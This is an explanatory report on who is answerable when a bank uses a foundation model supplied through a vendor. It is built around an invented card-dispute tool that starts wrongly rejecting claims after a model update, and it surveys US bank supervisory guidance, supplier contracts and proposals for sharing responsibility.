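# Who is answerable for AI models supplied through vendors

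## How a firm comes to use a model it has never seen

Many firms now use artificial intelligence that they neither built nor inspected. A bank, hospital or retailer buys software from a supplier, and the software contains a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that one company trains and others build products on. The buyer may never learn which model it is. When such a model makes mistakes that cost people money, disputes arise over who should have checked the model and who should compensate the people it harmed.

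Few firms could make an advanced model themselves. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the data, specialist staff and computing power required are beyond most organisations' reach. Companies that have these resources sell access to their models over the internet. A customer's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives an answer, and the customer pays for each call. Providers make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do, and smaller customers sign a standard-form contract. The model stays on the provider's servers, so a firm can build a whole product on it without ever holding a copy.

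### The card-dispute tool

For example, a regional bank's customers dispute card charges when a hotel bills them twice or a parcel never comes. Staff used to read each claim alongside the merchant's reply and decide whether to refund the money. The bank now buys a tool to do this from a vendor, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it. The tool gathers the claim, the transaction record and the merchant's reply, and sends them with some instructions to a foundation model running on a cloud host's servers. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the product on its own customers. Before signing, the bank tried the tool on a batch of old disputes and liked the results.

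Some months later the developer releases a new version of the model. It does better on most tasks, but in card disputes it gives more weight to a merchant's tracking number, even when the cardholder has shown that the parcel went to another address. The tool starts rejecting valid disputes, though nobody at the bank has changed anything. The case is invented, but ordinary commercial terms allow every step.

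### What each party can see, change and refuse

The developer knows the most about the model, including its training data, its test results and the weaknesses found in testing, and only the developer can retrain it. It knows the least about how the model is used, and may learn nothing about card disputes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several developers on its Bedrock service, and under AWS's *Data retention* rules it does not at present share customers' prompts or the models' answers with those developers. Developers can still set conditions on use. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 available on Bedrock only to customers who let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days for possible human review by AWS, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. If the vendor had picked one of these models, AWS could keep a cardholder's account of a hotel bill on its servers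 for up to 30 days under a rule the bank never negotiated. Developers also decide when a version ends. OpenAI, for example, publishes shutdown dates, after which a model stops accepting requests through its standard service.

Hosts control much of the timetable for retiring and updating models. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, customers get six months' notice of most retirements and 45 days' notice of the rest. After the retirement date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer, and AWS does not move anyone to a successor automatically. AWS's retirement dates can differ from the developer's, though GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a customer can set its deployment to update automatically, and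 Microsoft then moves it to the new default version within two weeks of the change. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice beforehand and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date, so the customer can switch back until then. A customer that refuses all updates can also keep the old version only until it retires. On Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies, customers who have opted out get errors after that date.

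The vendor writes the instructions that turn a general model into a dispute tool, usually as a system prompt, a standing text that the software sends with each request. It sees those instructions, the bank's inputs and the model's answers. It can keep the tool on one model version until that version is retired, switch to another developer, or add fixed rules of its own. In the example, the vendor left automatic updates on and did not rerun its tests during the notice period. Other firms in a chain may also add prompts. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts as a source of bias, describes a chain in which each organisation can see only its own additions, and deployers and users often do not know that others have added any.

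News of a model change passes down the same supply chain. *Action Required*, a notice on the software vendor Kore.ai's customer forum, told customers that Microsoft was retiring older versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They could move to a later version of GPT-4o, which needed no new prompts, or to GPT-5, which needed a small change. These customers had their own access to Microsoft's cloud, so they could act on the notice themselves. A bank whose vendor holds the cloud account learns of an update only if the vendor tells it.

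The bank can see which claims the tool rejected, who complained and how the appeals went. It can have an employee review the tool's decisions before refusal letters go out, reopen old decisions, or stop using the tool. It cannot inspect the model, and it cannot hold back an update unless its contract with the vendor gives it a say. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch in what each company knows. Developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use them. The companies that adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. The regulated firm understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses already found earlier in the supply chain.

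The cardholder sees a letter. She can appeal, complain or change banks, but she had no part in choosing the tool and may not know it exists.

Contracts follow the same path. In the example, the bank has a contract with the vendor, the vendor with the host, and the host with the developer. Risk managers call the vendor the bank's third party, the host its fourth and the developer its fifth, and they use "nth party" for anyone beyond the fourth. The bank and the developer have no contract with each other, which lawyers call a lack of privity, so the bank usually has no contractual right to ask the developer what changed or to claim money from it.

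The vendor has a contract with the model provider, but often a weak one. Cobbe and colleagues describe take-it-or-leave-it agreements in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. Losing one customer matters little to a large provider, while the customer may have built its product around that provider's service.

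### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see. A firm can generally identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with in turn, but it may not know who is beyond them. For the bank, the horizon falls somewhere around the host. Even if the bank found out which developer's model the tool uses, it would still lack the details of how the developer trained and tested the model.

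This matters most for risk assessment. Judging whether a model suits a purpose requires knowing both how it was built and the setting in which it will work. The developer knows how it was built and the bank knows the setting, but Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both. They add that having each firm test its own part may not solve this, because statistical guarantees that hold for one component may fail once it is combined with others.

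Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the regulated firm may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier that created the risk may not have noticed it. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' technologies interact, and appear only in use. A duty to disclose would deal with the first case, but it would have done little for the bank, because the fault came from combining the developer's new version with the vendor's old instructions. The developer's tests had shown an improvement, and the instructions had worked well with the old version.

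Some measures would let firms see further along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues mention technical tracking of data as it passes between firms, and "know your customer" checks by providers, like those banks already make. They concede that these checks reveal only one or two more links in the chain. They argue from how these services and contracts work, and do not count how many firms have lost sight of their suppliers. Their paper also dates from 2023, and describes OpenAI's commercial services as available only through Microsoft's cloud. AWS now hosts an OpenAI model too, so the developer's name is a weaker guide for a bank to whose terms govern the service.

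### Mapping the network

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) gives some idea of the part of the supply chain a firm cannot see. For each of 36 model providers, the researchers ran Google searches, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, for terms such as partnership, licensing and acquisition. A language model then went twice through every page they could retrieve and listed each relationship the page described. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 actors, mostly companies. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned ones, the researchers had a network of 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

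Of 50 relationships checked by hand against the original pages, 45 were right on every field, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified, for instance because a page had disappeared. This suggests that most relationships in the dataset are recorded correctly, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

Among companies with established ties, the best-connected tenth hold 80 per cent of all ties in the network, and the share is 85 per cent in the part that concerns models. Counting only relationships in which one organisation supplies another, the network contains 852 two-step descendants of OpenAI and 924 of Anthropic. Some entries closely resemble the bank's situation. IBM, for example, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Two vendors competing for the bank's business could easily be selling it the same model.

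The dataset is a fair guide to the large firms upstream but a poor one to the many small deployers downstream, which is where an injured customer would have to start. The search began with model providers, so it was bound to find them at the centre, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. The figures count ties without weighting them by revenue, and about 80 per cent of the links rest on a single document. The sources are public and mostly in English, so private deals are absent, and a regional bank's purchase of a dispute tool is unlikely to be reported.

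### "Nobody's fault"

Long supply chains also make it easy to pass on blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls this diffused responsibility. A developer's update can introduce errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing about the change or being able to reverse it. The deploying organisation then blames the update, while the developer blames the way others built the model into their product. Because there are few shared standards and records are poor, it is hard to establish who is right. The paper describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which injured people go from one support desk to the next.

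Their worked example, also invented, resembles the bank's. A company supplies hospitals with software that transcribes doctors' speech. An update improves the software overall but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, and another company's model, which uses those records to flag sepsis, begins to misjudge which patients are in danger. Several hospitals stop using the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the transcription company exists.

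Hopkins and colleagues sort the possible responses by what they achieve. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the card-dispute case, different parties control these responses. The bank can stop the harm today by giving disputes back to its staff. The vendor can return to the earlier version for as long as the host offers it, but only the bank can reopen the claims already rejected. Compensation depends on tracing the fault and on what the contracts allow. To prevent a recurrence, someone would have to test each new version on real disputes before it goes live, but the vendor has the technical access and the bank has the disputes.

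Changing vendors may not help, since the new tool may depend on the same model. A single company that owned the whole chain could find and fix the fault more easily, though Hopkins and colleagues expect it would have little incentive to admit to one. These conclusions come from a stylised case, which shows where redress can break down but not how often it does.

### Checking, paying and proving

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse three questions. The first is who must check and monitor the model, a duty called oversight that is owed mainly to a regulator. The second is who must compensate someone harmed or pay a penalty, which is called liability. The third is what counts as evidence that the model works, which is called assurance.

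In the example, each question can have a different answer. Bank supervisors expect a bank to manage the risks of what it buys, so the duty to check may well fall on the bank. The cardholder will also look to the bank for her money, but the vendor may bear the loss in the end if it gave the bank an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a named cause. As evidence, the vendor can hand over a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. That report may be entirely accurate while the tool goes on rejecting valid claims. Comparing the old and new versions on the same past disputes would have exposed the fault, but no one had agreed to do it.

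A bank's duty to oversee a tool is separate from its liability for cardholders' losses. The bank may still owe refunds after monitoring the tool carefully, and if it never checked the tool, it can be in breach of its duty to its supervisor even when no cardholder has lost anything. The two are still connected, since a breach of an oversight duty can bring a penalty, and proof of careful checking may help a firm when a court or a supervisor decides who pays.

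The dispute over who should answer stems from a split between knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that accountability is coherent only where one party has both, and in a chain like the bank's no party does. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on one firm makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. But shared responsibility invites the blame-shifting that Hopkins and colleagues describe, whereas a single answerable firm at least gives the cardholder one firm to turn to.

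There are four positions on who should answer for a model supplied through a vendor. The first is that the deploying firm should answer for everything it uses, because it chose the tool and deals with the people affected. The second is that each firm should answer only for its direct supplier, so that a bank checks its vendor, the vendor checks its host, and obligations pass up the chain contract by contract. The third is that the developer should answer for defects in its model, since only the developer can correct them at the source. The fourth is that a public supervisor should oversee the largest suppliers directly, because no single customer has the access or bargaining power to check them.

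## The view that the deploying firm answers for everything it uses

Bank supervisors held this view long before banks bought AI. A bank that pays another company to do part of its work remains responsible for the result. The three federal agencies that supervise banks in the United States are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The law firm Covington (2025) describes their traditional approach as holding banks responsible for overseeing vendors and managing the risks that vendors bring. The agencies wrote in a joint Federal Register notice (2023) that using third parties "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibilities, which include obeying consumer protection law.

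The rule applies even when the bank doesn't understand the technology. A bank answers for an AI dispute tool it buys just as it does for an outside call centre it hires.

### Why the deployer

The bank in the card-dispute example decided to let software judge its customers' claims. Neither the model's developer nor the vendor could have harmed the bank's cardholders if the bank had left the work with its staff. The bank also decided how many claims the tool would handle, whether an employee would read its rejections, and how customers could appeal. These decisions largely determine how much damage a faulty model does. If a tool wrongly rejects one valid claim in twenty, an employee who reads every rejection will catch most of the mistakes, but if the letters go out automatically, the customers wrongly rejected lose their money.

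The bank also keeps the savings when the tool works. If it could leave the losses with someone else, it would have a reason to buy cheaply and check little, and especially to outsource the work most likely to go wrong. A bank whose own staff rejected valid claims would owe refunds and have to explain itself to its supervisor. It should have the same obligations when a vendor's tool makes those mistakes.

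Under this rule, the cardholder does not have to investigate the supply chain. Her contract is with the bank, so she complains to the bank, which at least knows its vendor and tries to recover the money from it. Supervisors also benefit, because their examiners already work with the bank's records and have powers over its management. A supervisor that had to trace every fault to its origin before acting would soon reach the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

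Even if the bank doesn't understand the model, it can stop using it, and this is the strongest remaining argument for holding the bank answerable. It can return disputes to its staff the same afternoon without knowing why the tool is failing. It only needs to notice that the results are wrong, and no other company in the chain is better placed to do that. The developer may have excellent test results, but it has no record of which cardholders appealed and turned out to be right.

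The rule determines only who must answer first to the customer and the supervisor. The bank can still claim against its vendor, and the vendor against its own suppliers, as far as their contracts allow.

### From planning to exit

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) explains how a bank should carry out this duty. It replaced the agencies' separate guidance documents, the oldest from 2008, and covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, including software subscriptions. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) describes the life cycle of these relationships as planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination.

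During planning, before it picks a supplier, the bank works out what it wants from the arrangement, how customers could suffer if it went badly, and how it would move the work elsewhere or take it back. For the dispute tool, this means deciding how many trained staff to keep, because a bank that disbands its disputes team gives up much of its ability to stop using the tool.

During due diligence the bank looks at the vendor's finances, experience, legal compliance, security and reliance on subcontractors. For subcontractors, the agencies focus mainly on how well the vendor chooses and oversees them. They do not expect the bank itself to inspect the host and the developer, which means that much of what it knows about the foundation model will depend on how well the vendor has done that work. If the vendor produces a SOC report or a certificate, the bank should consider whether the scope covers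 the activity it is buying.

The agencies suggest that the contract cover performance measures, access to information, audits, customer complaints, subcontracting and termination. They also suggest that the supplier should tell the bank about significant operational changes, and that the bank should compare any cap on the supplier's liability with the losses the bank might suffer. The guidance predates most banks' use of foundation models and has no clause on model versions, but a bank could use the suggestion about notice to require a warning before the vendor moves to a new version. In the example, that clause would have been more useful than most of the others, because the fault came with an update.

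A bank monitors a supplier for as long as the relationship lasts. It reviews reports on the supplier's performance, tracks the volume and nature of complaints, and tests its own controls over the arrangement. In the example, the bank checked the tool on a batch of old disputes before it signed, but the tool no longer uses that version of the model.

When the relationship ends, the bank has to transfer the work, have its data returned or destroyed, and manage the effect on its customers. The option to exit also matters during the contract, because a vendor has less reason to listen to a bank that cannot leave.

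The agencies ask for more rigorous oversight where a supplier supports a "critical activity". This may be an activity that would expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier failed, or one that significantly affects customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical. A tool that decides whether customers get their money back could well support a critical activity because of its effect on them.

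The guidance is not law. A supervisor acts against a bank for breaking a statute or regulation, or for an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and the guidance explains how the agencies think banks can avoid both.

### Information the bank cannot obtain

The agencies' 2023 guidance covers suppliers that have no long operating history, refuse on-site visits, or will not or are not permitted to share what the bank requests. In these cases, the bank should identify and document the gap, understand the risk it creates, and consider how to reduce that risk. It might find other information about the supplier, add its own controls or monitoring, or choose a different supplier.

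Suppose the vendor of the dispute tool cannot show the bank the developer's test results for the model because the developer keeps them confidential. The bank could record that it has not seen them and ask the vendor for results on disputes like its own. It could also have staff read a sample of rejections every week. If the vendor would not reveal which model the tool used, the bank could buy from a competitor. None of these steps would give the bank the missing results, but each would reduce its dependence on them.

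This passage matters a good deal for AI because a bank buying a product built on someone else's model normally lacks information about it. The agencies treat this gap as a risk that the bank may accept, provided it knows what it is accepting. A bank that goes ahead cannot later use the excuse that the supplier did not provide the information, since it knew the information was missing when it signed.

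### The proposed replacement

On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed guidance to replace the 2023 document. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, reports that the agencies now consider the 2023 version "overly detailed" and accept that it has discouraged banks from working with newer companies. The proposal refers to a May 2026 executive order that directs the government to remove barriers to financial technology firms.

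The proposal replaces the detailed life cycle with four components. A bank identifies and assesses its risks, oversees them in proportion to their significance, makes informed decisions about the risks that remain, and sets up suitable governance. The proposal drops the long lists of points to consider in contracts and monitoring. Large banks have their own lists by now, but a smaller bank may miss being able to show a vendor that its request for audit rights came from its supervisors' guidance.

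The proposal also replaces the category of critical activities with "higher-risk" relationships. These are relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or regulation or, where such a disruption is materially likely, material harm to the bank's financial condition. Morrison Foerster expects many relationships that banks now call critical to fall within the new definition. The dispute tool fits it awkwardly. Significant effects on customers no longer count in their own right, and refunds on card disputes are unlikely to threaten a regional bank's finances, so the tool would have to qualify through a breach of law. The definition also depends on disruption, and the tool has not been disrupted in the ordinary sense, because it answers every claim on time even though some of the answers are wrong.

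The 2023 guidance calls for a bank to keep a complete list of its third-party relationships. Under the proposal, such a list "may be useful", and a bank may decide not to keep extensive records of low-risk suppliers, such as those doing clerical work. That is sensible for suppliers of stationery but less so for suppliers of software, who can add a foundation model to a product that the bank classed as low-risk years ago. A bank would need a list of its products to find out which ones relied on a particular model.

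Examiners would also defer more to the bank. They would consider its "reasonable judgment" about risk, and a departure from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. The proposal repeats the examples of a short history, refused visits and withheld information, but adds that a bank may find that other factors make up for them. Banks could also get help from consortiums, standard-setting organisations and outside auditors.

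The proposal would give banks more freedom in deciding how to check their vendors, but Morrison Foerster conclude that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. A bank that chose poor checks would be just as answerable as it is now. The law firm also warns financial technology companies not to expect gentler scrutiny from the banks they work with.

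The proposal is still open for comment. The agencies moved the deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The same deadline applies to a separate Federal Reserve guide for community banks. The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the new guidance is final, when the agencies plan to rescind it.

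### The gap in the model guidance

Supervisors also have guidance on models, which banks have long used to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. Its central requirement is validation, in which people independent of a model's makers test whether the model is fit for its intended use. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced their 2011 text with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

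One of the guidance's seven parts deals with vendor products. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies want the bank or an outside party to validate a vendor's model, and the bank to monitor it and document any customisation. Validation should generally come before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may go ahead if it has other controls. The depth of the testing should match the model's complexity and importance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the approach to vendor models as more streamlined than before, and notes that the agencies have narrowed the definition of a model.

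The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to models. As with the third-party guidance, supervisors do not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The accounting firm KPMG notes that they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

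The April guidance does not cover the dispute tool, however. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because they considered both novel and rapidly changing. This is a little odd, because the agencies would want someone to validate a conventional statistical model for scoring disputes before the bank used it. The bank's tool is built on a foundation model, which is harder to understand and may change without the bank's consent, yet the validation guidance does not apply to it.

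One reason for the exclusion is that methods designed for models that return the same output for the same input fit badly with a system that can word its answer differently each time. An opinion article in American Banker says the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but objects that nothing replaced it and predicts that examiners will ask their questions anyway. By June, regulators had promised a formal request for information on generative and agentic AI in banking models, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026).

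A tool left out of the model guidance is still supervised. Because the vendor is a third party, the 2023 guidance applies to the bank's relationship with it, and consumer law applies to the decisions made with the tool. But the bank lacks specific advice on how much testing is enough.

### What examiners may ask

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a partial answer, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework", addressed to its own examiners. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI. In a footnote the OCC explains that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models.

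The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, the dispute tool would warrant fairly strict controls if it rejects claims by itself, and lighter ones if it only prepares a file for an employee.

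The OCC places its component on third-party and vendor risk under assurance, along with testing, documentation and internal audit. It describes this group as providing evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. The OCC thus treats vendor risk partly as a matter of evidence, and a bank that relies on its vendor's word would have little to show an examiner under that heading.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also reports that, under the framework, a bank may reassess a use when a material change occurs, and may adapt the scope and frequency of its model checks where it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. These points fit the fault in the dispute tool quite closely, since the new version was better on average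 but worse on one kind of claim. A bank that followed only the overall accuracy figure might have recorded an improvement.

The framework uses the word "may" throughout because the OCC does not intend it to bind anyone. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that it sets no enforceable standards. A prudent bank will still read it, since it gives some indication of what an examiner might raise. The framework also comes from only one of the three agencies. If the regional bank has a state charter, its federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, whose examiners do not have to use the OCC's document.

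The Reserve Bank of India's guidance is stricter. It calls for independent validation of models that come from outside, while the American agencies let the bank using the model decide whether a product like the dispute tool needs it. Independent validation would have brought in a tester with no stake in the sale. It would have caught the fault only if someone had repeated it when the model changed, because the version the bank first bought worked well.

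### The rule applied to the dispute tool

The first question under the deployer's rule is whether the cardholder gets her money back. If she paid by credit card, the federal Regulation Z governs her claim. When a customer reports that goods never arrived, the card issuer may not deny the claim until it has made a reasonable investigation and determined that the goods were delivered, mailed or sent as agreed. The regulation has no exception for issuers that buy their investigations from someone else. A tracking number for a parcel that went to another address does not show delivery as agreed, so the bank cannot defend the rejection by explaining how its vendor's model weighs evidence.

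The bank should therefore reopen the claims rejected since the update and pay the valid ones. It should include claims from people who never appealed, since many customers accept a refusal letter as final.

An examiner from the bank's supervisor could ask why the bank treated a test on old disputes as sufficient, whether it knew that the vendor had turned on automatic updates, and who was reading the appeals. The supervisor might see a control that worked if the bank had noticed a rise in successful appeals within two weeks and stopped the tool, but would see a failure of management if the bank had learned of the same fault from a newspaper a year later.

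The vendor's share of the cost comes up only after that. According to the article in American Banker, vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees, while accountability rests with the institution. Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year for the tool, and the refunds and the review of old claims cost $900,000. Under that cap, the bank would recover at most $200,000, even if the vendor admitted full fault. An advocate of the rule would say the bank knew about the cap when it signed and could have weighed it against the savings.

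### A duty the bank may be unable to perform

Critics object that the bank may be unable to perform the duty the rule gives it. Besides the limits on its knowledge and control that Reed and colleagues point to, the bank often lacks the bargaining power to get better terms, and it may struggle to test the tool well enough to find a fault like this one. If the critics are right, banks will send vendors questionnaires and file the answers as proof that they asked, without making the tools any safer.

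The banking industry does not reject the rule. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report by several trade groups, supports the principles of the 2023 guidance but points to the growing market power of service providers. The groups' complaint is mainly about how to put those principles into practice, and the report discusses certification, better monitoring and more direct accountability for vendors as ways to help banks meet supervisors' expectations. The agencies have shown some sympathy. In November 2025 the OCC asked community banks about the difficulty of overseeing their main technology suppliers, and Covington read the request as a sign of possible interest in regulating such services more directly.

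Supervisors reply that they have never asked for complete knowledge. Their 2023 guidance allows for suppliers that will not answer, and in the 2026 proposal the agencies say they do not expect banks to eliminate third-party risk entirely. In the old 2011 model guidance, they took the same approach to software whose code the vendor kept secret. They told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching how the outputs move) and on benchmarking (comparing the results with those of another model or source). On this view, a bank's inability to oversee a product counts against buying it. A bank that cannot manage even these checks can limit the tool to small claims, have staff check its refusals, or do without it.

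This is a good answer for the bank's own decisions. The bank chose to automate refusals, and it could have had an employee read them without the developer's help. The objection is also weaker for liability than for oversight. It would be unfair to punish a bank for failing to find what it could not have found, but a refund is not a punishment, because the cardholder was owed the money before anyone bought the tool.

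The reply works less well when the supervisors suggest choosing another supplier, since the new vendor's tool may run on the same foundation model. A bank can always do without such tools, but this puts it at a greater disadvantage as competitors adopt them, and a small bank may find that its existing software now includes a model it didn't ask for. Dropping the tool also doesn't repair the model. The vendor loses a customer, but the developer may never learn why, and other banks' cardholders go on receiving the same refusals.

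## The view that each firm answers only for its direct supplier

On this view, a bank's only duty is to check the vendor it pays, which it can do even when it cannot inspect the developer. In the card-dispute example, the bank would never deal with the developer.

Four trade groups argued for this limit in their May 2026 report, which also defended the principles of the 2023 guidance. They were the Consumer Bankers Association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, the American Fintech Council and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, which develops operating standards for financial technology firms. The report drew on a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, PNC, the banking software company Fiserv and Anthropic, along with current and former senior officials of the banking agencies. The organisers promised not to attribute remarks, and attendance did not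 imply agreement with the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether an argument came from a bank or a supplier. An AI developer would benefit from a rule that kept thousands of banks from auditing it. But the report is fairly hard on large suppliers, with lengthy criticism of their refusal to share information.

### The proposed limit

The groups want the agencies to confirm that a bank's obligations "extend only as far as their third parties". Depending on the risk, a bank could assess and monitor its vendor's programme for managing subcontractors. It would also make sure that suitable expectations "cascade" from the vendor to its own suppliers (fourth parties) and beyond. The bank would not vet, monitor or audit those companies itself.

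Under this rule, the bank with the dispute tool could ask the vendor how it chose its model, who on its staff reads the host's notices, and whether it reruns its tests before accepting a new version. It could also ask for the latest test results. It would not question the developer. If the vendor had answered honestly about testing, the bank would have learned that the vendor had left automatic updates on.

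Existing guidance is close to this, since the agencies already focus mainly on how a vendor chooses and oversees its subcontractors. The groups worry that the 2023 text allows examiners to expect more when a subcontractor is integral to the service. A foundation model is integral to a tool that does little except call one, so the proposed limit would matter most for such tools.

The limit applies only to oversight, so the bank would still owe the cardholder her refund. It would change what an examiner could criticise.

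### Reasons for stopping at the contract

The first reason is that a bank has no contract with its vendor's suppliers. Roundtable participants said banks would sometimes face legal obstacles even in asking to read the contract between a vendor and its supplier. A bank required to oversee the developer would have no means of doing so.

Banks also want a fixed boundary because examiners differ. Participants reported that the rigour of an examination could depend on the agency, the region or the person in charge. The groups blame incentives, saying that examiners may damage their careers by missing a serious risk but face no consequences for demanding too much paperwork. Those incentives would probably lead examiners to expand an open-ended duty to look beyond the vendor. Some participants thought this had already happened abroad, and described the rules on subcontractors in the European Union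 and Singapore as too prescriptive.

Most of the argument is about bargaining power. According to the report, nearly all banks now rely on a handful of cloud companies and a small group of foundation model developers, and cannot credibly threaten to leave. A bank may ask repeatedly and still not learn how a supplier built its system or see its test results or performance data. The groups therefore want examiners to stop criticising banks for lacking information that no supplier will provide. They also suggest that banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests, so that the agencies can spot patterns and perhaps choose whom to examine directly under the Bank Service Company Act.

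This affects small banks most. In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, Ni (2026) reported that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk their banks take on.

Detailed guidance gives banks some of the leverage they lack. Banks told the groups that when an AI company resists a request, it helps to cite the passage in the 2023 guidance that recommends making it. Some feared that shorter guidance would weaken their bargaining position, and the replacement the agencies proposed in September is shorter.

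The last reason is that models keep changing. A bank could once study a system before buying it and expect it to stay much the same. Developers now update models often, a model can behave differently from one setting to another, and even a vendor acting in good faith may not have the information a bank's checklist requires. The groups say that examiners therefore ask for documents that do not exist and miss faults that appear only after launch, as the dispute tool's fault did.

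### Monitoring and circuit breakers

The groups would have banks shift much of their effort to after the purchase. Banks would limit their initial checks to the most serious risks, then monitor suppliers' performance continuously and maintain what the groups call "circuit breakers", which are controls, contractual rights and backup arrangements that let a bank notice when a service is getting worse, cut it off, and move the work to another provider or its own staff. The groups believe a bank with tested circuit breakers and a plan for putting things right manages its risk better than one with extensive paperwork but no plan.

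The bank might use successful appeals as a simple circuit breaker for the dispute tool. Suppose the tool normally rejects 400 claims a week, and four of those customers appeal and win. The bank decides that if more than ten win in a week, staff will review every new rejection until someone finds the cause. After the update, the tool wrongly rejects another 60 claims a week, and one in five of those customers appeals and wins. The weekly count of successful appeals rises to 16, so staff start reviewing every new rejection. In this invented example, the bank can act without knowing anything about the model.

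The breaker would trip late because appeals take time to decide, and refusal letters would go out in the meantime. It would also count only one in five of the people the bank had wronged, so the bank would still have to find the other 48 among each week's rejections and pay them.

The groups admit that tools for continuous monitoring are still at an early stage and ask supervisors to be patient. Some participants hoped that AI could eventually help banks map their suppliers' suppliers, if the data existed. The report is somewhat cautious about this and warns against answering questions about who is responsible with "AI will figure this out."

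The groups' remedy is also in tension with their complaint, because a circuit breaker may require a bank to switch providers, and they argue that other providers often do not exist. They qualify the remedy with "where technically and operationally feasible", and say that if a critical supplier's refusal gets in the way, the agencies should deal with it on the industry's behalf. So for the largest suppliers, even this position relies on a public supervisor.

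### What the standard terms pass on

Duties can pass down the supply chain only if each firm can get its own supplier to accept them. The groups' argument about bargaining power makes this doubtful. If a large bank cannot get test results from a developer, a small software vendor is unlikely to do better, and it has no guidance from a supervisor to cite. The groups themselves observe that many smaller technology vendors do not know the rules their bank customers must follow.

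A vendor building on a well-known model would normally start from the published terms of the developer or host. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. AWS holds customers and their users responsible for every decision they make with its AI services.

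OpenAI does warrant that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation. The documentation for a general-purpose model is unlikely to specify how much weight the model will give a tracking number in a card dispute, so the warranty would not help the vendor much. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a later version of OpenAI's agreement, effective 1 January 2026. A vendor signing now would need to check whether that version still contains the clauses described here.

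Some duties pass along the supply chain, but mostly towards the bank. Anthropic's customers must warn their own users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them, and must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how they use the service. The terms give them no matching right to ask how Anthropic tested a model, or to audit it.

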